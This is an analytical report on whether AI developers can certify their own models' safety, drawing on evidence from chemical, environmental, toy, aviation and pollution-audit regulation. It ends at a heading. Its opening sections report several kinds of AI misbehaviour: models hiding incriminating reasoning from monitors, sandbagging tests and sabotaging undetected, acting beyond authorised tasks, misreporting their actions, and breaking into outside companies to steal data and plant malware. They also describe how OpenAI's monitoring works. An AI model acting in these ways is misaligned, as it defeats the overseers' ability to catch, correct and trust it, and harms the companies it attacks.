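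After more tests, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, that the model meets the Critical threshold, meaning that with the right tools it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released the model two days later, 27 days after first treating it as possibly Critical.

The release was consistent with the framework, which permits a Critical model if the safeguards are good enough. It is much harder to say whether they were. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra resists attempts to bypass its restrictions much better than the previous model, Sol. Astra also drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But the overview also discloses that Astra is harder to monitor, because it has more control over its written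 reasoning than Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected.

If the flags depend partly on the model's written reasoning, some of the fall in flags could come from misbehaviour that the monitor no longer detects. OpenAI points out that the evasion appeared mostly when testers asked for it, and that other tests found Astra less likely than Sol to break rules. OpenAI may well be right, but deciding that these findings outweigh the concern about evasion took judgement, and the people who made that judgement worked for the company selling the model.

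On 28 September, OpenAI declined to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" (quoted in CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, 2026). The company had expected to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex the following month. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within the task users had authorised and whether it reported its actions accurately.

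OpenAI's halted rollout is the clearest case of a developer deciding that its own product had failed a safety threshold. Outsiders still couldn't tell how bad the results were, what the threshold was, or whether OpenAI had set it before seeing the results. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of Oxford welcomed the decision but wanted a way to find out how the company had made it. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, agreed with the decision and found it peculiar that anyone would debate whether to withhold a product that had missed its safety threshold.

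### What California and New York add

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has turned some of these promises into legal duties. A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework, and must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. The developer can still change the framework, but must publish any significant change and its reasons within 30 days. The law protects employees who assess serious risks if they report dangers. New York's RAISE Act is similar. The main duties in both laws apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

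| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation |
| Who judges whether a model is safe to release | The developer | The developer |

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains the reasoning behind the California law. Companies hold most of the technical knowledge, so the law relies on them to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies some power to verify the companies' claims. The aim is to produce evidence that can guide later policy. Verification is less developed, and Singer and colleagues think California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models.

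SB 53 addresses motivated judgement most directly by banning materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about a developer's compliance with its own framework. The ban exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances, so it deters lying but mostly doesn't reach sincere bias. Such an exemption would be hard to avoid, since fining people for honest mistakes might lead them to write less down. The fines are also small. One million dollars is less than six hours of Calder-5's hypothetical sales, although a public finding of dishonesty could cost a real company far more.

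Developers also keep much control over which promises the law covers. OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for legal purposes. It covers models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, models it uses only internally. OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as including internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements. Anthropic also handles its duties under SB 53 in separate documents. California may therefore be unable to enforce a promise that appears only in a voluntary policy.

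Even an enforceable promise needs interpreting. In 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI had released a coding model without the safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for a model with such strong hacking abilities. OpenAI answered that the requirement applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods, and that this one couldn't. OpenAI had written the requirement and was also the first to decide what it meant and whether it covered the model.

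Incident reporting has a similar gap. California's definition of a critical safety incident includes loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and only if the episode shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Nobody died when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, so whether a developer must report a similar event could depend on its own reading of "materially".

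### The case for letting the developer judge

The developer knows the model better than anyone else and can act on that knowledge immediately. In OpenAI's new monitoring system, for example, detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step of its output and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The system uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors. No outside body could do this job from a distance, and one that insisted on approving every training run would probably slow down safety fixes along with everything else.

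This is a good argument for leaving the emergency stop with the developer, but a weaker one for letting the developer certify a release, a decision that took weeks in Astra's case. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that structured safety documentation should exist before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and people outside the company could review that documentation.

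Even with access to its own systems, a developer may not notice what they are doing. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, recount that Anthropic's models broke into three outside companies after a contractor accidentally connected a test environment to the internet. The models stole data in one case and planted malware in another. Anthropic found out months later, when an announcement by OpenAI prompted it to review its records. OpenAI had focused its monitoring on the runs it thought most dangerous and had not covered every run that used tools. Freedman and Hadfield, who want licensed outside verifiers, add that the public knows about these incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them.

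The best evidence for self-certification is that developers sometimes act against their own commercial interest. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, says in eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* that a lab that slows down voluntarily hurts its position in the race, so labs don't do it lightly. OpenAI's August pause delayed research, and withholding GPT-6.1 Astra kept a finished product off the market.

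OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is weak evidence about what it would do if the model were its main product and a rival had just released a better one. Most of its product work and research continued through the pause. GPT-6.1 Astra would have replaced a model that had been out for less than four weeks, so OpenAI gave up much less by holding it back than it would have by holding back Astra itself. Caution also had some commercial value that autumn. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and the day after it withheld the model its president signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. None of this shows that the decision was insincere.

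Two developers can also reach opposite conclusions about whether to slow down. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that OpenAI announced its pause only days after Anthropic insisted its own safeguards were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down. Both companies could be right, since their models and protections differ. But both were also preparing share offerings, and an investor or a neighbour of the data centre had no independent way to check either claim.

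Nobody can work out a false-pass rate from decisions like these either. A company that stops a release has good reason to announce it. When staff disagree about a borderline result and the chief executive approves the model anyway, the public usually sees only a product launch and a long safety document concluding that the model passed. To estimate how often such passes are wrong, an outsider would need the test results and internal objections from the borderline cases that were approved.

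## What self-certification has done in other industries

Outsiders can't tell how often AI developers wrongly pass their own models, but they can study self-assessment in the American chemical industry. From 1989, many chemical companies belonged to a safety programme in which they assessed themselves. Since 1987, factories have had to report to the US government how much of each listed toxic chemical they release. Researchers have used these reports to test whether members' plants became cleaner than non-members' plants.

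### Responsible Care

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and hurt public opinion of the whole chemical industry. The industry's American trade association responded with Responsible Care, a set of more than 100 management practices that every member had to adopt. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association the result, which its chief executive had to sign but no outsider had to check.

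The practices didn't include emissions limits either. Members had to keep reducing their waste, but *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) points out that a company could do this by using less paper in its offices. A board member called the association's approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel companies that ignored the programme, but it had never expelled one.

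King and Lenox studied Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, using data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies. They weighted emissions of 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared each plant's total with the amount expected for its size and branch of the industry. Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to be members, and members improved more slowly than non-members. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies, but that analysis could use only the few companies that joined or left after 1990.

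The industry's total emissions, weighted for toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period. A typical member could therefore have cited real progress, and only a comparison with non-members would have shown that the programme probably contributed little to it.

Companies chose whether to join Responsible Care, so it is hard to tell what effect joining had. Members may have joined to get help with plants that were unusually difficult to clean up. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to address this by looking at companies with several plants. If officials in New Jersey force a company to clean up its plant there, joining Responsible Care costs the company less, because it already has to do some of the work. If it joins, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too, although nothing has changed in Louisiana. Comparing plants whose membership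 differs for this reason is better evidence of the programme's effect than simply comparing members with non-members.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger applied this method and a related one to data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution at the average plant was falling by 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to losing between three and four years of progress. King and Lenox suggest this could happen because membership can make careless companies look like careful ones, so campaigners and neighbours stop pressing them.

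The size of the effect is less certain than the single figure implies. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier version of the study, found that membership made no difference to pollution per employee on average, though air pollution per employee rose by 7–9% in several versions of the analysis. The method would also mislead if the company in the example moved its dirtiest work from New Jersey to Louisiana. We can be fairly confident that Responsible Care did not reduce pollution, but less confident that it increased it.

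In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that membership in Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a 69% reduction. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, which still implied savings of $180 million a year.

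One likely reason for the contrast is that an explosion wrecks the company's equipment and injures its workers, while a steady release of solvent vapour mostly harms the neighbours. Calder's safety conditions differ in the same way. Theft of Calder-5's weights would hurt Calder directly, which gives it a selfish reason to judge its security honestly, while most of the harm from a biological weapon would fall on strangers.

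### Adding an outside certifier

From 2005 the association required outside certification. Accredited auditing firms visited each company's headquarters and some of its plants. Every member had to complete its audits by the end of 2007 and renew its certificate every three years. This seemed like the obvious fix, because King and Lenox had written that outside verification might help distinguish clean companies from dirty ones.

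Adding third-party certification made no measurable difference. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members with non-members before and after the change, using 821 plants between 1996 and 2010, and found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years. Comparing changes rather than levels removes the effect of any lasting difference between members and non-members, so this is better evidence of cause than King and Lenox had. These studies can't rule out a small effect, especially on accidents, which are rare and therefore harder to measure.

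The auditors' task may explain the result. According to an early draft by Vidovic and colleagues (2013), they checked whether a company had a system for managing safety and pollution. A company could have an excellent system for setting targets and still set easy ones. The association had changed who decided whether members complied, but it still didn't require them to reach any particular level of emissions. An AI auditor who confirms only that Calder followed its own procedures would have the same problem.

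### Promising the regulator to behave

A 1995 US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) policy lets companies avoid much of the usual fine if they look for their own violations, report them promptly and correct them. Some companies also promise to keep policing themselves. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) used records from 1993 to 2003 of industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act to see which of them kept that promise.

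Facilities were more likely to keep their promise to improve when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the promise without an explicit threat of punishment. A manager who promises to improve while facing prosecution may only want to end the prosecution, whereas one who expects regular inspections has a continuing reason to do the work. Facilities with poor records, which most needed to improve, were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but "cannot replace traditional deterrence-based enforcement".

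*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that companies that reported their own violations and committed to self-policing later complied better and polluted less. The 2008 working version found strong evidence of improvement only among facilities with clean records. It also found that regulators reduced their scrutiny of facilities that policed themselves. Reduced scrutiny is a sensible reward for good behaviour, but it removes some of the surveillance that made the commitments to self-policing reliable.

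These facilities were not randomly assigned to make promises or receive inspections. Managers who report their own violations might have fixed them anyway, and regulators choose whom to watch partly based on past bad behavior. An EPA list of facilities with unresolved violations provides better evidence that attention itself matters. The list was meant for internal use, but some of the names became public from late 2011. *The Clean Air Act Watch List* (2016) uses this as a natural experiment and estimates that the probability of a violation fell by 10 to 15 percentage points after a facility first went on the list. The listed facilities were known offenders, and the effect of attention on a company with a good record could be much smaller.

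### Toys and the manufacturer's declaration

Many products on sale in the European Union have had no outside check. The manufacturer works out which legal requirements apply, tests the product or has someone test it, and compiles a technical file. It then signs an EU declaration of conformity, which makes it legally responsible for the claim that the product complies, and puts the CE mark on the product. For riskier products, the law also requires an assessment by a notified body, a private organisation that an EU state has designated for this work.

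European toy makers can rely solely on their own declaration that a toy meets safety requirements if they follow official European standards that cover all the relevant risks. The United States is stricter. After companies recalled millions of toys in 2007, many because of lead paint, Congress required makers and importers of children's products to have them tested by a laboratory that the Consumer Product Safety Commission accepts.

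| | EU toy covered by official standards | Toy sold in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Who declares that it complies | The manufacturer | The manufacturer or importer |
| Who pays for the tests | The manufacturer | The manufacturer or importer |
| What evidence the law requires | A technical file, including the company's own or a hired laboratory's tests | Tests by a laboratory the commission accepts |

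American companies still certify their own toys, but they can no longer freely choose the evidence for doing so. This limit is fairly loose. The toy maker can own the laboratory if the commission is satisfied with the safeguards against interference, and the laboratory normally tests samples that the company supplies. Because a factory could switch to a cheaper paint a week after the test, the rules also require new tests after important changes and at regular intervals.

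In Europe the main outside check is market surveillance, in which national authorities buy or seize products already on sale, test them and ask to see the technical file. Inspectors regularly find toys with banned chemicals, missing paperwork or small parts that can choke a child, and toys are among the products they report most often on Safety Gate, the EU's alert system.

These findings prove that some declarations are false, but they don't give a false-pass rate. Inspectors look for toys they already suspect, so the failure rate should be higher in their samples than in the shops. Some of the sellers they catch never assessed the toy and would probably ignore a requirement for outside testing too. Comparing injuries or recalls in Europe and the United States wouldn't show which system works better, because the two also differ in safety standards, liability law and how thoroughly inspectors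 check toys.

### Boeing's delegated inspectors

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is legally responsible for certifying aircraft, but it lets some Boeing employees act on its behalf while Boeing pays them. They approve parts of new designs and can issue the airworthiness certificate that each finished plane needs before delivery.

Two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, new flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. A House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had played down the importance of MCAS, and that some Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA had known about safety problems without telling the agency. In an internal survey from 2016, 39% of the authorised employees who answered said they felt undue pressure.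 The committee also criticised FAA managers for overruling their own technical experts in Boeing's favour, so moving every decision into the agency would not have removed the pressure.

At least part of the failure was deception. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had misled FAA officials about MCAS, and it agreed to pay $2.5 billion, most of it as compensation to airlines. A jury later acquitted the only one of the two to stand trial. The case is limited evidence about delegation in general. The FAA had delegated work to manufacturers for decades while flying became extremely safe, and there is no certification of the MAX done entirely by government engineers to compare with the actual one.

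The FAA took over issuing the final airworthiness certificates for all of Boeing's MAX planes in 2019, and for its 787s in 2022 because of production faults. From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the agency issued certificates for some of these planes in alternating weeks (FAA, 2025). In July 2026 the agency gave Boeing back the authority for all MAX and 787 planes. *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026) reports that Boeing's inspectors and the FAA's had been reaching similar findings.

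Alternating weeks between FAA and Boeing inspectors was a clever way to test a self-certifier, because both groups saw planes from the same factory. But Boeing's inspectors knew about the comparison, and they may become less strict now that it has ended. Agreement between the two groups also doesn't mean that either would catch every defect. In January 2024 a panel flew off an Alaska Airlines MAX that was a few months old. The FAA was issuing every MAX certificate when that plane left the factory. The bolts that should have held the panel were missing, and neither an FAA inspector nor a Boeing inspector could have seen that at the end of the line.

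The restored authority also has little to do with the mistake that caused the crashes. MCAS was part of the design, so a perfect final inspection would have confirmed that both planes matched the design. The FAA has kept more control over design. The FAA (2026) states that it performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and other novel or critical areas for the smaller MAX-7, which it approved in August 2026. In November the Transportation Department's inspector general opened an audit of how well the FAA oversees manufacturers and their suppliers, according to Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit*.

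### When a company's own word has been reliable

The nuclear power industry is the standard example of successful self-regulation. American operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which assesses its members' plants. King and Lenox cite the political scientist Joseph Rees, who credited the institute with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. Rees also stressed that the institute had a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The institute twice gave the commission its own assessment of a member, and in one of those cases the commission ordered a shutdown. The industry was also small and faced little competition, so one can't be sure how much the commission contributed to the institute's success.

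King's later work supports a similar conclusion. *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, a summary from his business school, Tuck School of Business, lists impartial evaluation and pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation as features of effective programmes. Self-certification seems to need an outcome that outsiders can measure, a real chance of inspection, and a penalty large enough to matter. Any one of these alone does little. Chemical companies had to report their emissions throughout the 1990s, but Responsible Care did not penalise members that lagged behind.

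The penalty has to grow as the chance of detection shrinks. Suppose Calder could gain $240 million by falsely declaring that Calder-5 meets its safety condition and skipping eight weeks of trials. If inspectors would catch one such lie in ten, a fine deters Calder only if

$$0.1 \times \text{fine} > \$240\text{ million}, \quad \text{so the fine must exceed } \$2.4\text{ billion}$$

That is close to what Boeing agreed to pay in 2021, and 2,400 times the maximum fine for a single violation in California. If inspectors caught half of all such lies, a penalty of $480 million would be enough.

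Measurement may be the hardest of the three to arrange. King and Lenox could do their study only because the United States had detailed public reporting rules and the chemical industry was one of the country's most closely measured industries. They thought a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries. Their data also came from the companies themselves, and they admit that members may have looked dirtier partly because of their more careful reporting. For AI, the nearest equivalent would be comparable test results for every developer's models, including developers that have promised nothing.

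## Who chooses and pays the auditor: evidence from environmental audits

When a company's own pollution reports are unreliable, the obvious remedy is to have someone else take the measurements. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to hire a state-certified audit firm to measure what comes out of their pipes and chimneys, but each factory chooses and pays its own auditor. In 2009, four economists and the state regulator stopped about half the factories in two industrial regions from choosing or paying their auditors, and left the other half under the existing system. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes what happened over the next two years. The experiment is probably the best evidence available on whether an outside certifier's findings depend on who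 hires it.

### A market in clean reports

*Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from the development research funder 3ie, traces the audits to 1995, when farmers sued the state government for letting factories dump waste into an irrigation canal. The High Court ordered outside audits in addition to the regulator's own inspections. The regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, is responsible for roughly 20,000 plants and didn't have the staff to inspect them all.

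The audit rules look strict. Each audit team has four members with degrees in subjects such as chemistry and environmental engineering, and visits each plant for about a day in each of three seasons. No team may audit more than 15 plants a year, and no audit firm may audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. An auditor that files false reports can lose its certificate, and a plant that files no report can lose its water and electricity.

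Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the factories all told the economists that the reports were unreliable. Audit prices also suggested this. Plants that hired their own auditors reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees, then about $480, and before the experiment people in the trade said that 10,000 could buy a report. Three visits with proper laboratory analysis would have cost up to about 40,000 at the textile plants that made up most of the sample, so firms charging 24,000 were presumably not taking all the measurements.

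Auditor shopping can produce prices like these. A plant wants a cheap report with low pollution readings, and an audit firm that agrees on the readings in advance can skip the sampling and undercut an honest competitor. The regulator didn't trust the reports, so it only skimmed them. Industry then asked the High Court to scrap the audits, arguing that the regulator wasn't following up on them, but it lost the case.

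### Four changes at once

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. Of these, 233 were randomly assigned to a new four-part system, and the other 240 kept hiring their own auditors.

1. The researchers drew an auditor at random for each plant, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
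3. Engineers from independent colleges back-checked a random 20% of the readings. They measured the same pollutants at the same spot, typically ten days after the auditor, and arrived unannounced. The auditors knew the odds but not which readings the engineers would repeat.
4. In the second year, an auditor's pay depended on how closely its readings matched the back-checks.

The pay formula started from the gap between the two readings for each pollutant, measured against how much that pollutant normally varied:

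$$\Delta = \frac{\text{auditor's reading} - \text{back-check reading}}{\text{standard deviation of back-check readings}}$$

One of the pollutants was biochemical oxygen demand, which measures how much oxygen the waste will use in a river. The legal limit was 30 milligrams per litre. At plants whose waste water got no further treatment, back-checks averaged 191, with a standard deviation of 203. An auditor who wrote down 28 where the engineers found 191 would score (28 − 191) / 203, or about −0.8, where zero is a perfect match. The formula averaged these scores separately over six water pollutants and three air pollutants, then averaged the two results.

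| Auditor's accuracy in the second year | Pay per audit (rupees) |
|---|---|
| Most accurate half | 52,500 |
| Next quarter | 40,000 |
| Least accurate quarter | 35,000 |

Average pay stayed at 45,000, so the bonus did not increase the budget. But because pay depends on rank, half the auditors earn the top rate even if all of them are bad. The published formula also lets positive and negative gaps cancel, so an auditor who read one pollutant too high and another too low could still score near zero. Neither flaw seems to have ruined the scheme, but an auditor who stayed in it for ten years might learn to exploit them.

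### What the auditors wrote down

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also back-checked a sample of the plants that still hired their own auditors, without warning the auditors. For particulates, the soot and dust from a boiler chimney, these auditors had reported 93% of plants as within the limit. They had placed 73% of plants between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The engineers found only 19% of plants in that range, and 59% over the limit.

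The engineers did not find the cluster of readings just below the limit that the auditors had reported. They would have found it if it had an innocent cause, such as factories cleaning up only as much as the law demands, or officials setting the limit where most factories already were. The engineers also found more very clean chimneys than the auditors had reported. The auditors had apparently written down a safe-looking number without measuring, even at plants where an accurate reading would have made the client look better.

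Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings at these plants were false passes. Under the new system, about 5% were, a fall of 80%. Duflo and colleagues report the first three rows of the table below or the figures needed to calculate them. The last two rows come from dividing figures in the first three.

| | Plant hires its own auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to back-checks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
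| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| False passes, as a share of all readings | 28.8% | 5.4% |
| Share of over-limit readings that auditors passed | 65% | 14% |
| Share of auditors' passes that were false | 34% | 8% |

(If auditors sometimes reported a clean reading as dirty, the last three rows are slightly too low.)

Gujarat's ordinary auditors passed 65% of the readings that should have failed, close to the 70% of unsafe models passed by the hypothetical lenient certifier described earlier. A pass from one of these auditors lowered a regulator's estimate of the chance of a violation from a little under one in two to about one in three. The new system brought auditors close to the hypothetical strict certifier, which passed 10% of unsafe models, but it did not make them fully honest. They still placed 39% of particulate readings in the band just below the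 limit, where back-checks found 14%.

The experiment is mainly about lying, because an auditor who invents a reading knows that it is invented. Reading a pollution meter leaves little to interpret, so the experiment can't confirm that taking away the client's power to hire and pay the auditor also reduces sincere bias.

### The same firms under both sets of rules

In the second year of the experiment, 15 of the 34 audit firms audited both plants assigned to them at random and plants that had hired them. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm only with itself, its readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at the assigned plants than at the plants that had hired it. The comparison across all firms gave a difference of 15 points.

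The same audit firm behaved differently at different plants, so the results can't be explained by honest firms volunteering for the new system while dishonest ones stayed away. This also rules out the explanations that better-paid firms could afford to be honest, since a firm could spend its extra income on any of its work, and that firms behaved well because they knew researchers were studying them.

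Stricter licensing requirements would probably have changed little, because the firms already knew how to measure pollution. Every firm had the regulator's certificate and staff with the required degrees. Yet the same firm reported differently depending on whether the factory could dismiss it, even in the same season and with the same kind of equipment.

When the researchers compared each firm's readings directly with back-checks at the same plant, the improvement fell from 0.21 to 0.15 standard deviations and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.12). That analysis used about 1,100 readings, while the others used 13,000, so the loss of significance may only be due to the smaller sample.

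Some psychologists have argued that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved with a client. Gujarat's auditors fit that description well at the plants that hired them, but they did not show the same bias at the other plants. This is encouraging for anyone designing a certification system.

### Which part did the work

Nobody knows how much each of the four parts contributed, because every plant in the new system got all four, and 473 plants were too few to test them separately. Duflo and colleagues also doubt that some of the parts would work alone.

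Higher pay is the easiest to rule out as a complete explanation. Travel, samples and laboratory work made a proper audit cost a firm about 26,000 rupees more than an invented one, but the new system paid only about 21,000 rupees more than the market. A typical firm would therefore have made more money by taking the higher fee and continuing to invent the numbers, or by sharing the extra with the plant. It needed some other reason to be honest, such as fear of losing its place in the scheme after a bad back-check.

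With back-checks alone, plants would still choose their auditors, so a reputation for leniency would still bring in business. If auditors were assigned at random but their fees were not fixed, an auditor could charge any amount for a good report because the plant could not switch to another auditor, or a plant could pay too little for a real audit.

Two comparisons suggest that the accuracy bonus and the back-checks each made audit reports more accurate. Reported pollution in the new system fell gradually during the first year, probably because plants were getting cleaner, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation just as the accuracy bonus started. Plants outside the scheme showed no such jump. When audit firms received surprise back-checks at plants that had hired them, their later reports on other such plants became more accurate. The researchers did not randomise either comparison,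 and they call the second one tentative.

A back-check rate of one in five is more demanding than it sounds. If an auditor invents the results of ten visits and the engineers choose independently, the chance that they repeat at least one is

$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89$$

One mismatch between an audit firm's reading and the engineers' proves little, because a factory's pollution can change a lot in ten days. It is much harder to explain a firm's readings that way if they are always lower than the engineers'.

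### Customers who can go elsewhere

Vehicle testing gives some idea of what happens when a government controls the fee but customers still choose the certifier. In several American states, private garages test whether cars meet emissions limits. A driver whose car fails must pay for repairs, so nearly every driver wants a pass. The neighbours who breathe the exhaust have no say in which garage does the test.

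In California many of these garages also sold repairs, which gave them a reason to fail healthy cars, but Thomas Hubbard found a stronger incentive to be lenient. In *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* (2002), he estimated that drivers were about 30% more likely to return to a garage that had passed their car than to one that had failed it. Competition for customers can therefore make garages lenient even without bribes. His earlier study of the same market, *An Empirical Examination of Moral Hazard in the Vehicle Inspection Market* (1998), found signs that private inspectors helped cars pass.

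More competition seems to make garages more lenient. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel, 2013) analysed 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 garages in New York, where the state caps the price of a test. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. New garages appeared to use leniency to win business. The study was not an experiment, and places with many garages may differ in other ways, but we would expect garages to lose the customers they failed if drivers were looking for a garage that would pass them.

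The New York garages couldn't compete much on price, so they competed on leniency. This supports the suspicion that a fixed fee would have achieved little in Gujarat without random assignment. It also gives some reason to doubt that a healthy market for AI certification needs many licensed firms. If Calder can choose among six certifiers, each has reason to worry that Calder will switch to one of the other five if it fails Calder-5.

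Reputation can give auditors a reason to report accurately. Duflo and colleagues mention evidence that more accurate auditors could charge higher prices even in Gujarat's ordinary market, and they expect reputation to matter more where a few large firms dominate. But they add that in the United States, reporting has not stayed reliable without regulatory oversight, even in very concentrated markets.

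Bond ratings offer a comparison from outside environmental auditing, since a rating agency certifies how likely a borrower is to repay. In 1974 Standard and Poor's switched from relying on investors' fees to charging the companies that issued the bonds. Moody's had already made the same change, so Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, could use its ratings of the same bonds as a benchmark. Standard and Poor's had been giving lower ratings than Moody's, and after the change its ratings rose to match. They rose only for bonds with higher expected fees or weaker credit, where the conflict of interest was greater. This pattern is hard to explain if payment made no difference, but the comparison can't show which agency was right before 1974, so the higher ratings weren't necessarily wrong. Strobl and Xia (2011), cited by Duflo and colleagues, compared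 an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. The gap between the two agencies' ratings of the same companies was wider when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

### Cleaner plants, and which ones

Besides producing more honest reports, the new system reduced pollution. About six months after the last audits, surveyors measured pollution at 408 of the plants, and those in the new system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from J-PAL, the economists' research network, puts the reduction at 28%. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

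The share of readings within the limit rose by a statistically insignificant 2.7 percentage points. The improvement came from the dirtiest plants, which polluted less but mostly stayed over the limit. Plants slightly over the limit probably had little reason to change because they had little to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its electricity in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was less than one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit.

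The average also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants among those that hired their own auditors. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings cuts the estimated reduction roughly in half, to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues argue against the cap because those plants had long records of violations and other samples from them were also far above average.

They estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300, but they call these numbers far from definitive. Benefits a quarter as large would still exceed the costs.

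The effect may have been so large partly because the old system was so bad. Where auditors are already mostly honest, random assignment has less to correct and would probably cut false passes by less than 80%. The experiment lasted only two years, and engineers who keep checking the same firms could eventually start colluding with them. Random assignment also leaves two problems unsolved. Roughly 30% of plants in both groups filed no audit in each year, and auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its filters on the day and switch them off afterwards.

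### When the government sends its own inspectors

An alternative to reforming the audits is more inspections by the Pollution Control Board, whose inspectors don't depend on factories for their jobs or pay. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports the economists' test of this, partly at the same plants. They doubled the rate of inspection for some plants, spreading the extra visits among them at random, and compliance rose only slightly.

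The researchers say compliance rose only slightly because the random inspections were poorly targeted. When the regulator chooses where to inspect, it visits half of the plants less than once a year and may visit those it expects to be dirtiest ten times. The random inspections often went to plants where there was little to find. Using a model fitted to the experiment, Duflo and colleagues estimate that inspections targeted by the regulator reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. That estimate comes from simulation and depends on the model, whereas the rise in compliance was measured in the experiment.

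The inspectors were independent, but the study found that the regulator knew little about how much each plant polluted, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. Even an agency that nobody can bribe or dismiss may therefore inspect the wrong sites.

Random assignment stopped plants from picking a friendly auditor, and random back-checks kept auditors from knowing which false readings would go unchecked. Random inspections, however, wasted visits. A regulator of AI developers could likewise choose Calder's certifier at random but use its own judgement about which models to examine most closely.

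### What Gujarat kept

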